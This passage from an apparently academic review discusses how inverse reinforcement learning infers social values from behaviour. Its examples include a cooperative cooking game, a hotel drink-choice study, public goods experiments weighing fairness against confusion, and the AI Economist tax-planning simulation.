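The algorithm, maximum entropy deep IRL, extends Ziebart and colleagues' approach to neural networks. It starts with an arbitrary reward function, trains an agent to maximise it, and counts how often the agent visits each state. It then changes the reward for each state in proportion to

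participants' visits − agent's visits,

so states that participants visited more often than the agent become more rewarding. These steps repeat until the agent behaves like the participants. Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on each group's recordings, and two more for comparison, one on only the shared onions and one on only the cooked ones.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered in the first round, and white participants shared 0.14. The recordings suggest more sharing, about 0.6 onions per soup, based on 476 shared onions and 2,482 cooked ones. The averages may treat people who delivered few soups differently. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives the learned rewards on a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1. The table also shows its "sharing ratio", the average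 reward per step for sharing an onion divided by the average for cooking it.

| Recordings used for training | Reward for an onion on the bridge | Reward for the other chef holding an onion | Sharing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked onions only | – | – | 0.43 |
| White participants | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Shared onions only | – | – | 0.78 |

The agents are in the expected order, but the ratio is a poor measure of the weight they give to sharing. It is below 1 even for the agent trained only on sharing. It also seems to exaggerate the gap between the groups. White participants shared a little over half as much as Latino participants, yet the agent trained on their play is barely distinguishable from one trained on play with no sharing.

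The learned reward cannot show why people helped. Participants could see both scores and the bot's calls for help, but the 18 inputs included neither. Someone who shared an onion may have cared about the other chef, wanted to raise the total score, disliked being ahead, or just responded to a request.

### Taking the reward to a new situation

Oliveira and colleagues first tested the agents in six new kitchen layouts without further training. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. But its highest ratio, 0.81, came in a layout where sharing an onion took more steps than cooking it, which is another reason not to treat the ratio as a measure of willingness to help.

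The second test was a simulated donation problem. The agent and a poorer companion each lose 1 or 2 units of money per step. Every so often, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and its companion receives 2. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. Oliveira and colleagues kept the learned values but replaced "onions in the pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on white participants, and still did so when they varied the length of the game and the expenses.

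This result follows almost directly from the carried-over numbers. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it has money and a penalty of 1 for running out, so a step without money leaves it 2 worse off. If a donated unit keeps the companion solvent for one more step, donating is worthwhile when the risk of a penniless step later is less than half the value the agent places on its companion having money. The agent trained on white participants would accept a risk of up to 4%, and the one trained on Latino participants up to 13.5%.

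The researchers decided by hand that an onion in the other chef's hands corresponds to money in the companion's account, which was the harder part of the generalisation. They could instead have carried over the reward for an onion on the bridge as a reward for the act of giving. An agent with that reward would donate even to a companion who did not need the money. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this in future.

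### Is the difference cultural?

Oliveira and colleagues expected Latino participants to help more because earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist. The first-round difference fits this prediction but is small compared with the differences between individuals. The reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. In an earlier version of the paper, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation together account for only 8%.

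The difference was also statistically significant only in the first round. Participants whose partner had helped them in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, although the bot followed the same script as before. A fixed reward based on the 18 inputs cannot explain this change. If the first-round reward represents a cultural value, a minute of help from the partner affected behaviour more than that value did.

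The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the white participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women. The group difference remained, however, after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics. They do not report participants' experience with video games, which could matter in a timed game.

Suppose leaving an onion on the bridge takes 2 seconds and saves the other chef 4, and the other chef earns 0.4 points per second. The gift is worth 1.6 points to the other chef. A beginner who also earns 0.4 points per second gives up 0.8 points, so sharing is worthwhile with a λ of at least 0.5. An expert who earns 0.8 points per second gives up 1.6 and needs a λ of at least 1. Two people with a λ of 0.7 would therefore behave differently because one is better at the game. Experience could also have the opposite effect, since a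 beginner struggling with the controls may not notice the bridge.

Participants received a flat $2, so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might also change if soups earned money.

The experiment is good evidence that IRL can detect a difference in average behaviour between two sets of recordings, but much weaker evidence that the difference is a cultural value, which should show up in more than one task and last longer than one round. In both groups, the standard deviation of sharing was larger than the mean. This suggests that many people shared little or nothing and a few shared a lot, so a group's average may not describe its typical member.

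### Which rule people follow when they help

In the cooking game, participants could only help or not help, so their choices reveal little about the kind of outcome they wanted for others. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) studied these preferences directly by removing the helper's own interest. Each participant imagined managing a hotel and chose one of four drinks to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each drink. The guests were passive and the participant had nothing to gain, so single-agent IRL is again appropriate.

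Gates and colleagues compared four rules. In one of their tables, each rule favours a different drink.

| Drink | Enjoyment of the two guests | Rule that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | Make the guests as equal as possible |
| Second | 5 and 8 | Help the worse-off guest (maximin) |
| Third | 4 and 11 | Maximise the total |
| Fourth | 12 and 2 | Make one guest as happy as possible |

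Most of the 20 tables were less clear-cut, with one drink often doing well under several rules. Gates and colleagues therefore scored every drink under all four rules, dividing each score by the best available in that table. They then used maximum entropy IRL to find the weights θ that best explained each person's choices:

P(drink) ∝ exp(θ₁F₁ + θ₂F₂ + θ₃F₃ + θ₄F₄),

where F₁ to F₄ are the drink's four scores and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The next table shows the percentage of participants for whom each rule received the most weight. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

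| Situation | Participants | Worse-off guest | Total | Equality | Happiest guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| A robot is the manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Robot manager, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Robot manager, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| Participant is a guest but does not know which | 33 | 48% | 18% | 6% | 27% |

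Helping the worse-off guest was the most common rule in every situation. In the first situation, weights learned from half the participants and half the tables predicted the other participants' choices on the remaining tables 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When participants were guests themselves, they chose larger totals more often. A single set of weights fitted to all their choices put 0.52 on the worse-off guest and 0.48 on the total. Some of these participants described the choice as a gamble, so their answers may reflect their attitude to risk as well as their concern for others.

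These percentages probably make people look more single-minded than they are. Because the weights must add up to 1, the formula limits how consistent it can predict a person's choices to be. For the four drinks above, it predicts that someone who cares only about the worse-off guest will choose the second drink 33% of the time. Real participants were much more consistent, so the best fit tends to put all the weight on one rule, even for someone who cares about two. A separate comparison with random choices avoids this problem. In the first situation, participants' choices scored 19.7 standard errors above chance for helping the worse-off guest, 11.2 for the total and 10.9 for equality. They scored no better than chance for making one guest as happy as possible.

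In a second experiment, 45 people served the same guests two or three times from the same table. Serving the second drink twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the third drink and then the fourth gives them 16 and 13, which is better for whoever ends up worse off. An observer who looked at each serving separately would wrongly conclude that someone who did this first maximised the total and then tried to make one guest as happy as possible. The short-sighted observer in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same mistake, but here there is no partner who responds.

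Participants seemed to keep a running total across servings. When Gates and colleagues analysed the combined result of two servings, helping the worse-off guest best described 87% of people, but only 58% for the first serving alone and 46% for the second alone. Choices were harder to predict with three servings, where the fitted weights predicted the exact combination 11% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. When Gates and colleagues showed new participants the combined totals directly, helping the worse-off guest again described more than 80% of them.

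This rule may not apply more widely, because all the choices were hypothetical and the tables contained only close trade-offs. Gates and colleagues expect that almost anyone would prefer 4 and 80 to 4 and 4, however much they like equality. They also cite a 1984 experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which people divided fruit between two recipients. 82% chose the division that was best for the worse-off recipient when the recipients needed the fruit for their health, compared with 28% when the recipients differed only in taste.

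### What a value means and how much it counts

Gates and colleagues could infer weights because they had already defined each rule and given participants the guests' enjoyment as numbers. Oliveira and colleagues' neural network had no such definitions, so the researchers had to decide afterwards which parts of its reward represented altruism. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the problem into two steps, first learning what each value means in a given setting and then how much weight an agent gives it.

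For the first step, experts compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one of them expresses a named value, such as sustainability. If A(τ) is the total reward for sequence τ under that value, the rating for τ over τ′ is

y = exp A(τ) / [exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)].

A rating of 0.5 means the two are equally good. The algorithm adjusts a neural network until its rewards reproduce these ratings. Watching someone who acts on the value would reveal less, because a person who always takes the best of three actions never shows which of the other two is better.

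The second step keeps these rewards fixed and infers the weights from an agent's behaviour, using the same type of IRL as Oliveira and colleagues. The result depends on the size of each rating. In one of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' examples, where lower ratings are better, a city route is rated 1.8 for time and 2.0 for fuel, and a motorway route 2.1 and 1.2. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel has a total of 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway even though it is slower. An observer who knew only which route was better on each value would think this driver cared more about fuel.

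They tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between five actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. The learned meanings gave the right answer in over 98% of comparisons between random action sequences. The method then recovered the weights of six different firefighters to within about 0.002.

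In the second, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the three meanings almost perfectly and reproduced every driver's routes, but it often got the weights wrong. For one driver, the true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this happened because faster roads in the simulation also tend to use less fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The drivers, unlike the firefighters, also made no mistakes that could have revealed how strong their preferences were.

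The wrong weights would matter if fuel use and travel time were no longer correlated, for example because the driver bought an electric car. The observer would expect this driver to give up some time to save energy, which the driver would never do. The observer has the same problem with efficiency and equality when the most efficient division of money is also the most equal.

These tests were easier than real applications would be, because the observer knew how often each simulated agent would take every action and did not have to estimate this from limited recordings. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. If white and Latino participants had different ideas of what counts as helping in the cooking game, researchers using the method would mistake that for a difference in how much they value helping. Researchers could check for this by asking people from both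 groups to rate the same recordings.

The framework cannot represent some social preferences. Its weights cannot be negative, so it cannot describe a spiteful player as wanting others to do badly. It also values each step separately and adds up the results. Serving the third drink and then the fourth treats the guests unequally at each step, even though their totals end up nearly equal. This could count as fair under this method only if the description of each state included the running totals.

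Finally, each simulated agent acts alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the roads have unlimited capacity, so no driver can slow another down. On real roads, a driver may leave the motorway to avoid traffic, and an observer who ignored the other drivers could mistake this for a preference for quiet streets.

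## People contributing to a shared pot over many rounds

In a public goods game, several people decide at the same time how much to put into a shared pot, see the result and decide again. Nobody follows a script, so each player's environment is mostly other people who are also working out what to do.

In the standard linear version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, including the one who contributed it. If c_i is player i's contribution, that player's payoff for the round is

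x_i = 20 − c_i + 0.4·(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).

A contributed token therefore costs its owner 0.6 and earns the other three players a total of 1.2. Everyone earns 32 if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Selfish players who understand the game and know when it ends should contribute nothing.

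Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected results from 237 linear public goods games with 17,940 participants. The average opening contribution was 49%, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this pattern comes from social preferences or confusion.

### Disappointed cooperators

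Those who explain contributions by social preferences say that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can produce this behaviour. Suppose the other three players all contribute the same amount. Up to that amount, each token a player contributes costs them 0.6 and reduces their lead over each of the others by 1, which is worth β to them. A player with a β above 0.6 will therefore match the others, but won't give more, because they would fall behind. The altruism formula cannot produce matching. If λ is the weight a player puts on each other player's payoff, contributing a token is worth −0.6 + 1.2λ whatever the others do, so the player gives everything if λ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

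Experimenters often look for conditional cooperators with the strategy method, which asks people in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Thöni and Volk that classed 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free riders, who give nothing.

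On this view, contributions decline because conditional cooperators discover the free riders. Suppose two of a player's three partners contribute 10 tokens each and the third contributes nothing. Each token the player contributes then narrows their lead over the two contributors but puts them further behind the free rider, so contributing is worthwhile only if 2β − α is at least 1.8. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most 1 and α is at least β, which means 2β − α cannot exceed 1, so one free rider is enough to stop a fair-minded player from contributing. If 19.2% of people are free riders, nearly half of all players will have at least one among their three partners.

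### Players who give to computers

The rival explanation is that many players are selfish but do not understand the game at first, and contribute less as they learn what pays. Houser and Kurzban (2002) tested this in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* by having each person play in a group where they knew all the other players were computers. No other person benefits from contributions in such a group, so concern for others cannot explain them.

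Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people fall into the same behavioural types when they play with computers as when they play with humans. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half the participants look like conditional cooperators, and they are more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

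Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, studied 616 participants in Lausanne in the four-player game described above. Everyone first played one round with computers that contributed at random, but 82% still contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four people, with different feedback after each round.

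| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 points |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Others' contributions and own earnings | 40 | About 3.4 points |

Contributions fell about 1.5 points per round faster when players were shown their own earnings as well as what everyone had contributed. Players who understand the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so showing them the earnings should make no difference. The faster fall is therefore strong evidence of learning, although seeing their earnings may also have made some people think more about money.

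Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that information about others had a negligible effect, because contributions fell only 0.9 points per round faster than with no feedback. This conclusion is less secure because the confidence interval runs from about 2.2 points faster to half a point slower. The true effect could therefore be larger than the effect of adding earnings.

After the nine rounds, participants played with computers again and gave between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback they had received. Improvement was greatest among those who had seen their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin then asked whether someone who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25% correctly answered no. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible and 6% to make more than others. But 40%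 still reported a concern for others, with 28% saying they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% to help the group.

### Learning in large and small groups

If contributions decline because people learn, they should decline faster in games where learning is easier. Burton-Chellew and West measure this by the share of a player's possible payoff range that the player controls. With N players and a return of m per token, this share, which they call influence, is

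(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

It is 33% in the four-player game. In a larger group, or with a higher return, changes in the others' contributions more easily hide the cost of a player's own. For example, contributing all 20 tokens in the four-player game costs a player 12. The other three have to contribute 30 more tokens in total to hide this cost, half of their maximum. In a group of 40 with the same return, the others need to contribute only 0.8 more tokens each.

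Burton-Chellew and West tested this with 216 people who did not know they were in a public goods game. The participants put coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds and saw what came out, unaware that the output depended on other players. The last column of the table is calculated from the altruism formula.

| Group size and return | Influence | Contributions | Smallest λ that makes contributing worthwhile |
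|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% | 0.75 |
| 12 players, 0.4 | 12% | Ended just above 50% | 0.14 |
| 3 players, 0.8 | 11% | Ended just above 50% | 0.13 |

The black-box players could not have been reacting to free riders, because they did not know anyone else was involved. The experiment therefore shows that learning alone can produce the usual decline in contributions.

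Contributions in the 237 ordinary games also fell faster when influence was higher, but this is weaker evidence for learning than it seems. The smallest λ that makes contributing worthwhile is λ* = (1 − m)/[m(N − 1)], and influence equals λ*/(λ* + 1), so the games where learning is easiest are also those where contributing takes the most altruism. Burton-Chellew and West found that several models in which altruists persist longer when contributing does more good predicted the declines less well, even though their own measure ranks the games in the same order as λ*.

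Two of their other findings separate the explanations better. Influence mattered less when players could see the others' earnings. This makes sense if players were learning by comparison, but it is harder to explain by altruism, because showing earnings does not change how much good a token does. They also analysed ten games with a return above 1, where contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, and found that people still began by giving only 66% on average. Neither altruism nor informed self-interest explains this, although a player who strongly dislikes falling behind might hold back if they expected others to do so.

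### Players who had passed a test

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) defend social preferences as an explanation for cooperation in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants more training than usual and required them to answer a quiz correctly before starting. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who still gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

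By Wang and colleagues' measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to the question Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to maximise earnings if the others give 30 tokens, while Burton-Chellew and colleagues asked whether the best amount depends on what others give. Someone can correctly answer "nothing" to the first question and still wrongly think their own contribution will influence the others in the same round.

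In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), Fosgaard and Wengström argue that Wang and colleagues cannot show that training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They add that measured confusion depends on how the game is described, for example as giving to a common pot or taking from it.

Wang and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. They argued that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for new experiments, but it does not help an observer interpret records of people who received ordinary instructions.

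The experiments suggest that contributions partly reflect confusion and partly reflect concern for others. Trained players treat humans and computers differently, which confusion alone would not explain, but untrained players give nearly as much to computers as to people. An observer who assumes that everyone understands the game will therefore overestimate how much players care about others.

A recent field study complicates both accounts. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups, and if a group did not repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. The study found that a key source of the long-term decline in cooperation was departures from rational behaviour that varied over time. If so, people who contribute less are not always doing so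 because they have learned that it earns them more.

### Fair-minded or confused

This dispute is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its competence, which they call its planner. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose a player always contributes the average of what the others gave in the last round. The player may be fair-minded and understand the game, or may be selfish and wrongly believe that matching the others earns the most. Armstrong and Mindermann would add that the behavior equally fits a player who wants nothing but has a planner that always matches the others. A player who matches out of habit or because of a norm, whatever the payoffs, is similar to this last case. Watching more rounds of the same game will not separate these explanations, but watching the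 player in other situations can.

| Player | With people | With computers | With people, after learning that keeping tokens always earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded (β above 0.6) and understands the game | Matches | Gives nothing | Matches |
| Selfish, but thinks matching earns the most | Matches | Matches | Gives nothing |
| Follows a habit or norm of matching | Matches | Matches | Matches |

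An observer can identify fair-minded players by having them play with computers, and confused players by teaching them the game. Both methods are needed because someone who gives to a computer after training may be following a norm or may still be confused. A dictator game would also help, since its payoffs are easier to understand and the player has no partner's contribution to match.

All these tests assume that people want the same things in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that an observer has to supply it and cannot derive it from behaviour. Without it, an observer could claim that people care about the computers' earnings, or that they reason well when playing with people and badly when playing with machines. Few would believe either claim, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational.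 But an algorithm that infers rewards lacks these judgements unless someone builds them in.

The decline in contributions is ambiguous in the same way. Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 0, a player is equally likely to contribute any number of tokens from 0 to 20, so the average is 50%. At k = 0.4, a selfish player contributes 18% on average. A selfish player whose k rises from 0 to 0.4 therefore reproduces the fall from 49% to 18% that Burton-Chellew and Guérin found in groups that saw only their own earnings. If the observer assumes that k is 0.4 throughout, a fall in λ from 0.5 to 0 gives exactly the same choice probabilities in every round. The observer would then conclude that the player had gradually stopped caring about others, when the player had only learned to choose more carefully.

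### Sorting players by the shape of their records

Averages hide large differences between individuals. When researchers sort players into types such as free riders and conditional cooperators, they usually label the remaining 16% to 32% "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues set out to explain these players' behaviour without assuming what anyone wants. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people from published experiments that lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

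They first grouped players with similar records, using a measure of distance called dynamic time warping. Suppose one player contributes everything for three rounds and then nothing for two, while another contributes everything once and then nothing for four rounds. A round-by-round comparison finds a difference in rounds 2 and 3. Dynamic time warping can stretch either record, so it matches the first player's three high contributions to the second player's single one and finds no difference. For records x and y, it builds up the distance from

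D(i, j) = (x_i − y_j)² + min[D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1)],

where D(i, j) is the smallest total difference between the first i rounds of one record and the first j rounds of the other. Hausladen and colleagues applied this to each player's own contributions and the average of the others' contributions together.

Grouping together people who stop contributing at different times is useful if they are reacting to different partners, but it can also combine people with different motives. Someone who stops in round 3 of 10 may be retaliating or may have learned that contributing less earns more, while someone who stops in round 9 may have been selfish all along and waiting for the end.

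Hausladen and colleagues formed six clusters from the 362 people who played 10 rounds in groups of four. In the table, separation is on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that members are on average as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Fit is the log-likelihood of the choices under the model described next, and values closer to 0 indicate a better fit.

| Cluster | Typical record | Separation | Fit |
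|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | Low throughout | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Switchers | Jumps between high and low | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Threshold switchers | High, then suddenly low for good | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Gradual decliners | High, then lower towards the end | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| Unconditional cooperators | High even when others give little | 0.29 | −0.67 |
| Consistent cooperators | High in generous groups | 0.48 | −0.33 |

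The free riders and consistent cooperators form clear groups, but the Switchers do not. Overall, 70.5% of the variation in these records lies within clusters, and 27% of people are closer on average to another cluster than to their own.

Hausladen and colleagues tested whether the clusters were stable by repeating the analysis on random samples of 80% of the players. The new groupings were very similar to the original one, with a score of 0.86, where 1 means identical. Yet individuals returned to their original cluster only 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the clusters' numbering changed between samples.

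### Two hidden intentions

Hausladen and colleagues then applied hierarchical inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL that researchers developed to study animals. It assumes that a player has several intentions, each with its own reward function, and switches between them without the observer seeing which is active. The state s is the others' average contribution and the action a is the player's own, both sorted into five levels. Each intention therefore assigns a reward to 25 combinations. The player is assumed to learn the value of each action by the rule

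new Q(s, a) = (1 − η)·old Q(s, a) + η·[r(s, a) + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward under the active intention, η is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. They set γ to 0.99. The algorithm searches for the rewards that make the observed contributions most likely, along with the probability of switching from one intention to the other after each round.

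Hausladen and colleagues settled on two intentions, which they call cooperative and defective. Going from one to two gave the largest improvement in predicting choices the model had not seen. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, by 75.2. Lower values are better, so a single intention does best on this criterion. They still chose two, partly because adding a third or later intention raised the criterion by even more.

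Free riders and consistent cooperators kept the same intention for most of the game, while switchers changed intention about half the time. Hausladen and colleagues looked for switchers in all the experiments by selecting clusters with frequent changes of intention and little correlation from one round to the next. These clusters contained 628 people, or 21.4% of the total.

| Rounds | Switchers | Share | Group size |
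|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 of 1,110 | 41% | 10, 40 or 100 |
| 10 | 123 of 362 | 34% | 4 |
| 20 | 49 of 498 | 10% | 3 to 5 |
| 30 | 0 of 968 | 0% | 4 |

Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try out both approaches early on and settle on one if the game is long enough. But the games differ in more than length. All the 7-round games come from one set of experiments with unusually large groups, where Burton-Chellew and West's results suggest learning is slow. The 20-round games include some in which players could punish one another, which gives people a reason to contribute steadily. A better test would apply the method to the first seven rounds of the 30-round games. If the explanation is right, many of those players should look like Switchers too.

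### Switching, guessing or learning

The Switchers' choices may not require two intentions. If a player changes intention with probability q after each round, whichever intention is active, the correlation between one round's intention and the next is 1 − 2q. At q = 50% the correlation is zero, and the player behaves as if tossing a coin each round to decide whether to give a lot or a little. A single noisy policy would produce the same record. The Switchers' estimated rates are between 39% and 48%, which gives correlations between 0.22 and 0.04. Hausladen and colleagues say that a rate of about 50% indicates neither noise nor gradual learning, but switching at that rate would look like noise.

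A selfish learner could also produce such a record. Someone who does not know whether contributing pays might give 20 tokens in one round and none in the next to compare the results. In the four-player game, they would earn 26 tokens by giving 20 when the others give 45 in total, and 24 by giving nothing when the others give 10 in total. They would wrongly conclude that contributing pays better, and might need several more tries to correct the mistake. They want only money throughout, but the algorithm would infer that they repeatedly switch between wanting to cooperate and wanting to defect.

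The threshold switchers raise the same problem. A player who learns in round 4 that keeping tokens earns more, and never contributes again, looks like someone whose intention changed. So does a conditional cooperator who has just discovered a free rider. The model fits the gradual decliners worst. We would expect this if some of them were learning slowly, because the model has only two fixed sets of rewards to describe a steady fall.

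The model represents the other players only by their average contribution, which it uses as the state. This adds to the uncertainty, because the method is single-agent IRL and everyone in the group may be learning. If the others become less willing to reciprocate and the player gives less as a result, the drop can appear in the model only as a change in the player's intention or as noise.

The inferred rewards also don't separate fairness from confusion. A high reward for contributing a lot when others do could fit either a fair-minded player or one who thinks matching is profitable. Hausladen and colleagues chose the labels "cooperative" and "defective" after comparing the intentions with people's contributions, so they describe behaviour more than motives. To test whether what people want really changes, researchers could fit a model with one fixed reward and gradual learning to the same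 records and check whether it predicts better than the original model. They could also ask players after each round what they think will earn the most.

The answer affects how to treat someone who stops contributing. Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience, because Switchers often return to cooperation and a group that retaliates may break down unnecessarily. This makes sense if a low contribution is a temporary lapse. But if the player has learned that keeping tokens pays, patience will not bring the contributions back, and the others will lose 0.6 on each token they continue to give.

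## A simulated economy with taxes, and the values a tax schedule implies

In an economy with taxes, a government decides how much of each extra dollar people keep. It may change the rate in response to what they do, whereas the return on each token in a public goods game stays the same from round to round. An observer of the economy can try to infer what the workers want and what values guide the government.

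In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small economy of this kind, later named Gather-Trade-Build. Four simulated workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone. A worker can sell these materials to the others or use one unit of each to build a house, which pays between 11.3 and 22.2 coins depending on the worker's skill. All workers have the same selfish reward function. The reward rises with the worker's own coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with the labour that every action takes.

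Each run has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner, another learning program, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The workers share the revenue equally. The planner sees their positions, coins and trades, but not their skills or how much labour they have done.

The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation learned to specialise without being assigned jobs. The least skilled gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses.

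### The planner's goal

The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income, which earlier sections called efficiency. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient G, a standard measure of inequality. With x_i for worker i's coins and N for the number of workers,

G = Σ Σ |x_i − x_j| / (2N·Σ x_i) and equality = 1 − G·N/(N − 1),

where the double sum runs over all pairs i and j. The factor N/(N − 1) rescales the measure so that it is 0 when one worker has everything and 1 when all have the same. With two workers, it is the simple measure of equality used at the start.

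Suppose four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins. G is 0.25, equality is 0.67 and productivity is 1,000, so the product is 667. A tax that left each worker with 225 coins would lower productivity to 900 but raise the product to 900.

Multiplying the two measures may seem like an even balance between them, but it favours the poor strongly. If we rank the four workers from poorest (x₁) to richest (x₄), the product simplifies to

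2·x₁ + (4/3)·x₂ + (2/3)·x₃ + 0·x₄.

An extra coin for the richest worker therefore doesn't change the product. With two workers, the product is twice the poorer one's income, so the planner has a maximin preference. Adding up the Fehr-Schmidt values of workers whose α and β sum to 1 gives the same formula.

The table compares the learned taxes with three alternatives. The Saez formula, by the economist Emmanuel Saez, calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly those incomes respond to tax.

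| Taxes | Productivity | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,285 | 39% | 1,278 |
| US federal rates for 2018 | 2,656 | 48% | 1,261 |
| Saez formula | 2,759 | 52% | 1,435 |
| Learned by the planner | 2,907 | 57% | 1,664 |

The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. But the planner's choice among the learned taxes, the Saez formula, the US rates and no taxes would reveal little about its values. Suppose an observer assumes that the planner maximises productivity × equality^m, where m measures its concern for equality. The learned taxes produce higher productivity and equality than the US rates or the Saez formula, so a planner with any positive m would prefer them to either. It would prefer them to having no taxes only if m is above 0.32. The observer would therefore learn only that m is at least 0.32, when it is actually 1.

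Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2022) repeated the comparison in six scenarios with four or ten workers. In the main scenario, learned taxes scored 12% higher than the Saez formula on the product with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. On a second goal, the workers' average utility weighted toward those with low incomes, the gains were 8% and 2%. The Saez formula always scored higher than the US rates on this second goal, but often scored lower on the product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the goal and on the actions available to workers. In this simulation, for example, workers cannot hide income.

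### People in the same world

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested one learned schedule on people recruited online, who played in groups of four and earned more if their worker did well. To keep the game manageable, the researchers removed trade and counted only building as labour. On equality multiplied by productivity, the learned schedule did better than no taxes but only about as well as the Saez formula. On a measure of utility that gives poorer players more weight, it scored 42, significantly better than the other three systems, which scored 37 or less.

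Some people blocked others' access to materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers did not do. They could have done this out of spite or to keep the materials for themselves. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade was partly responsible, since a simulated worker can profit from a neighbour who has something to sell. They excluded 14 of the 125 games because output was very low, usually a sign of connection problems or inactive players. The exclusions may have removed some of the games with the most blocking.

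### Larger and more varied economies

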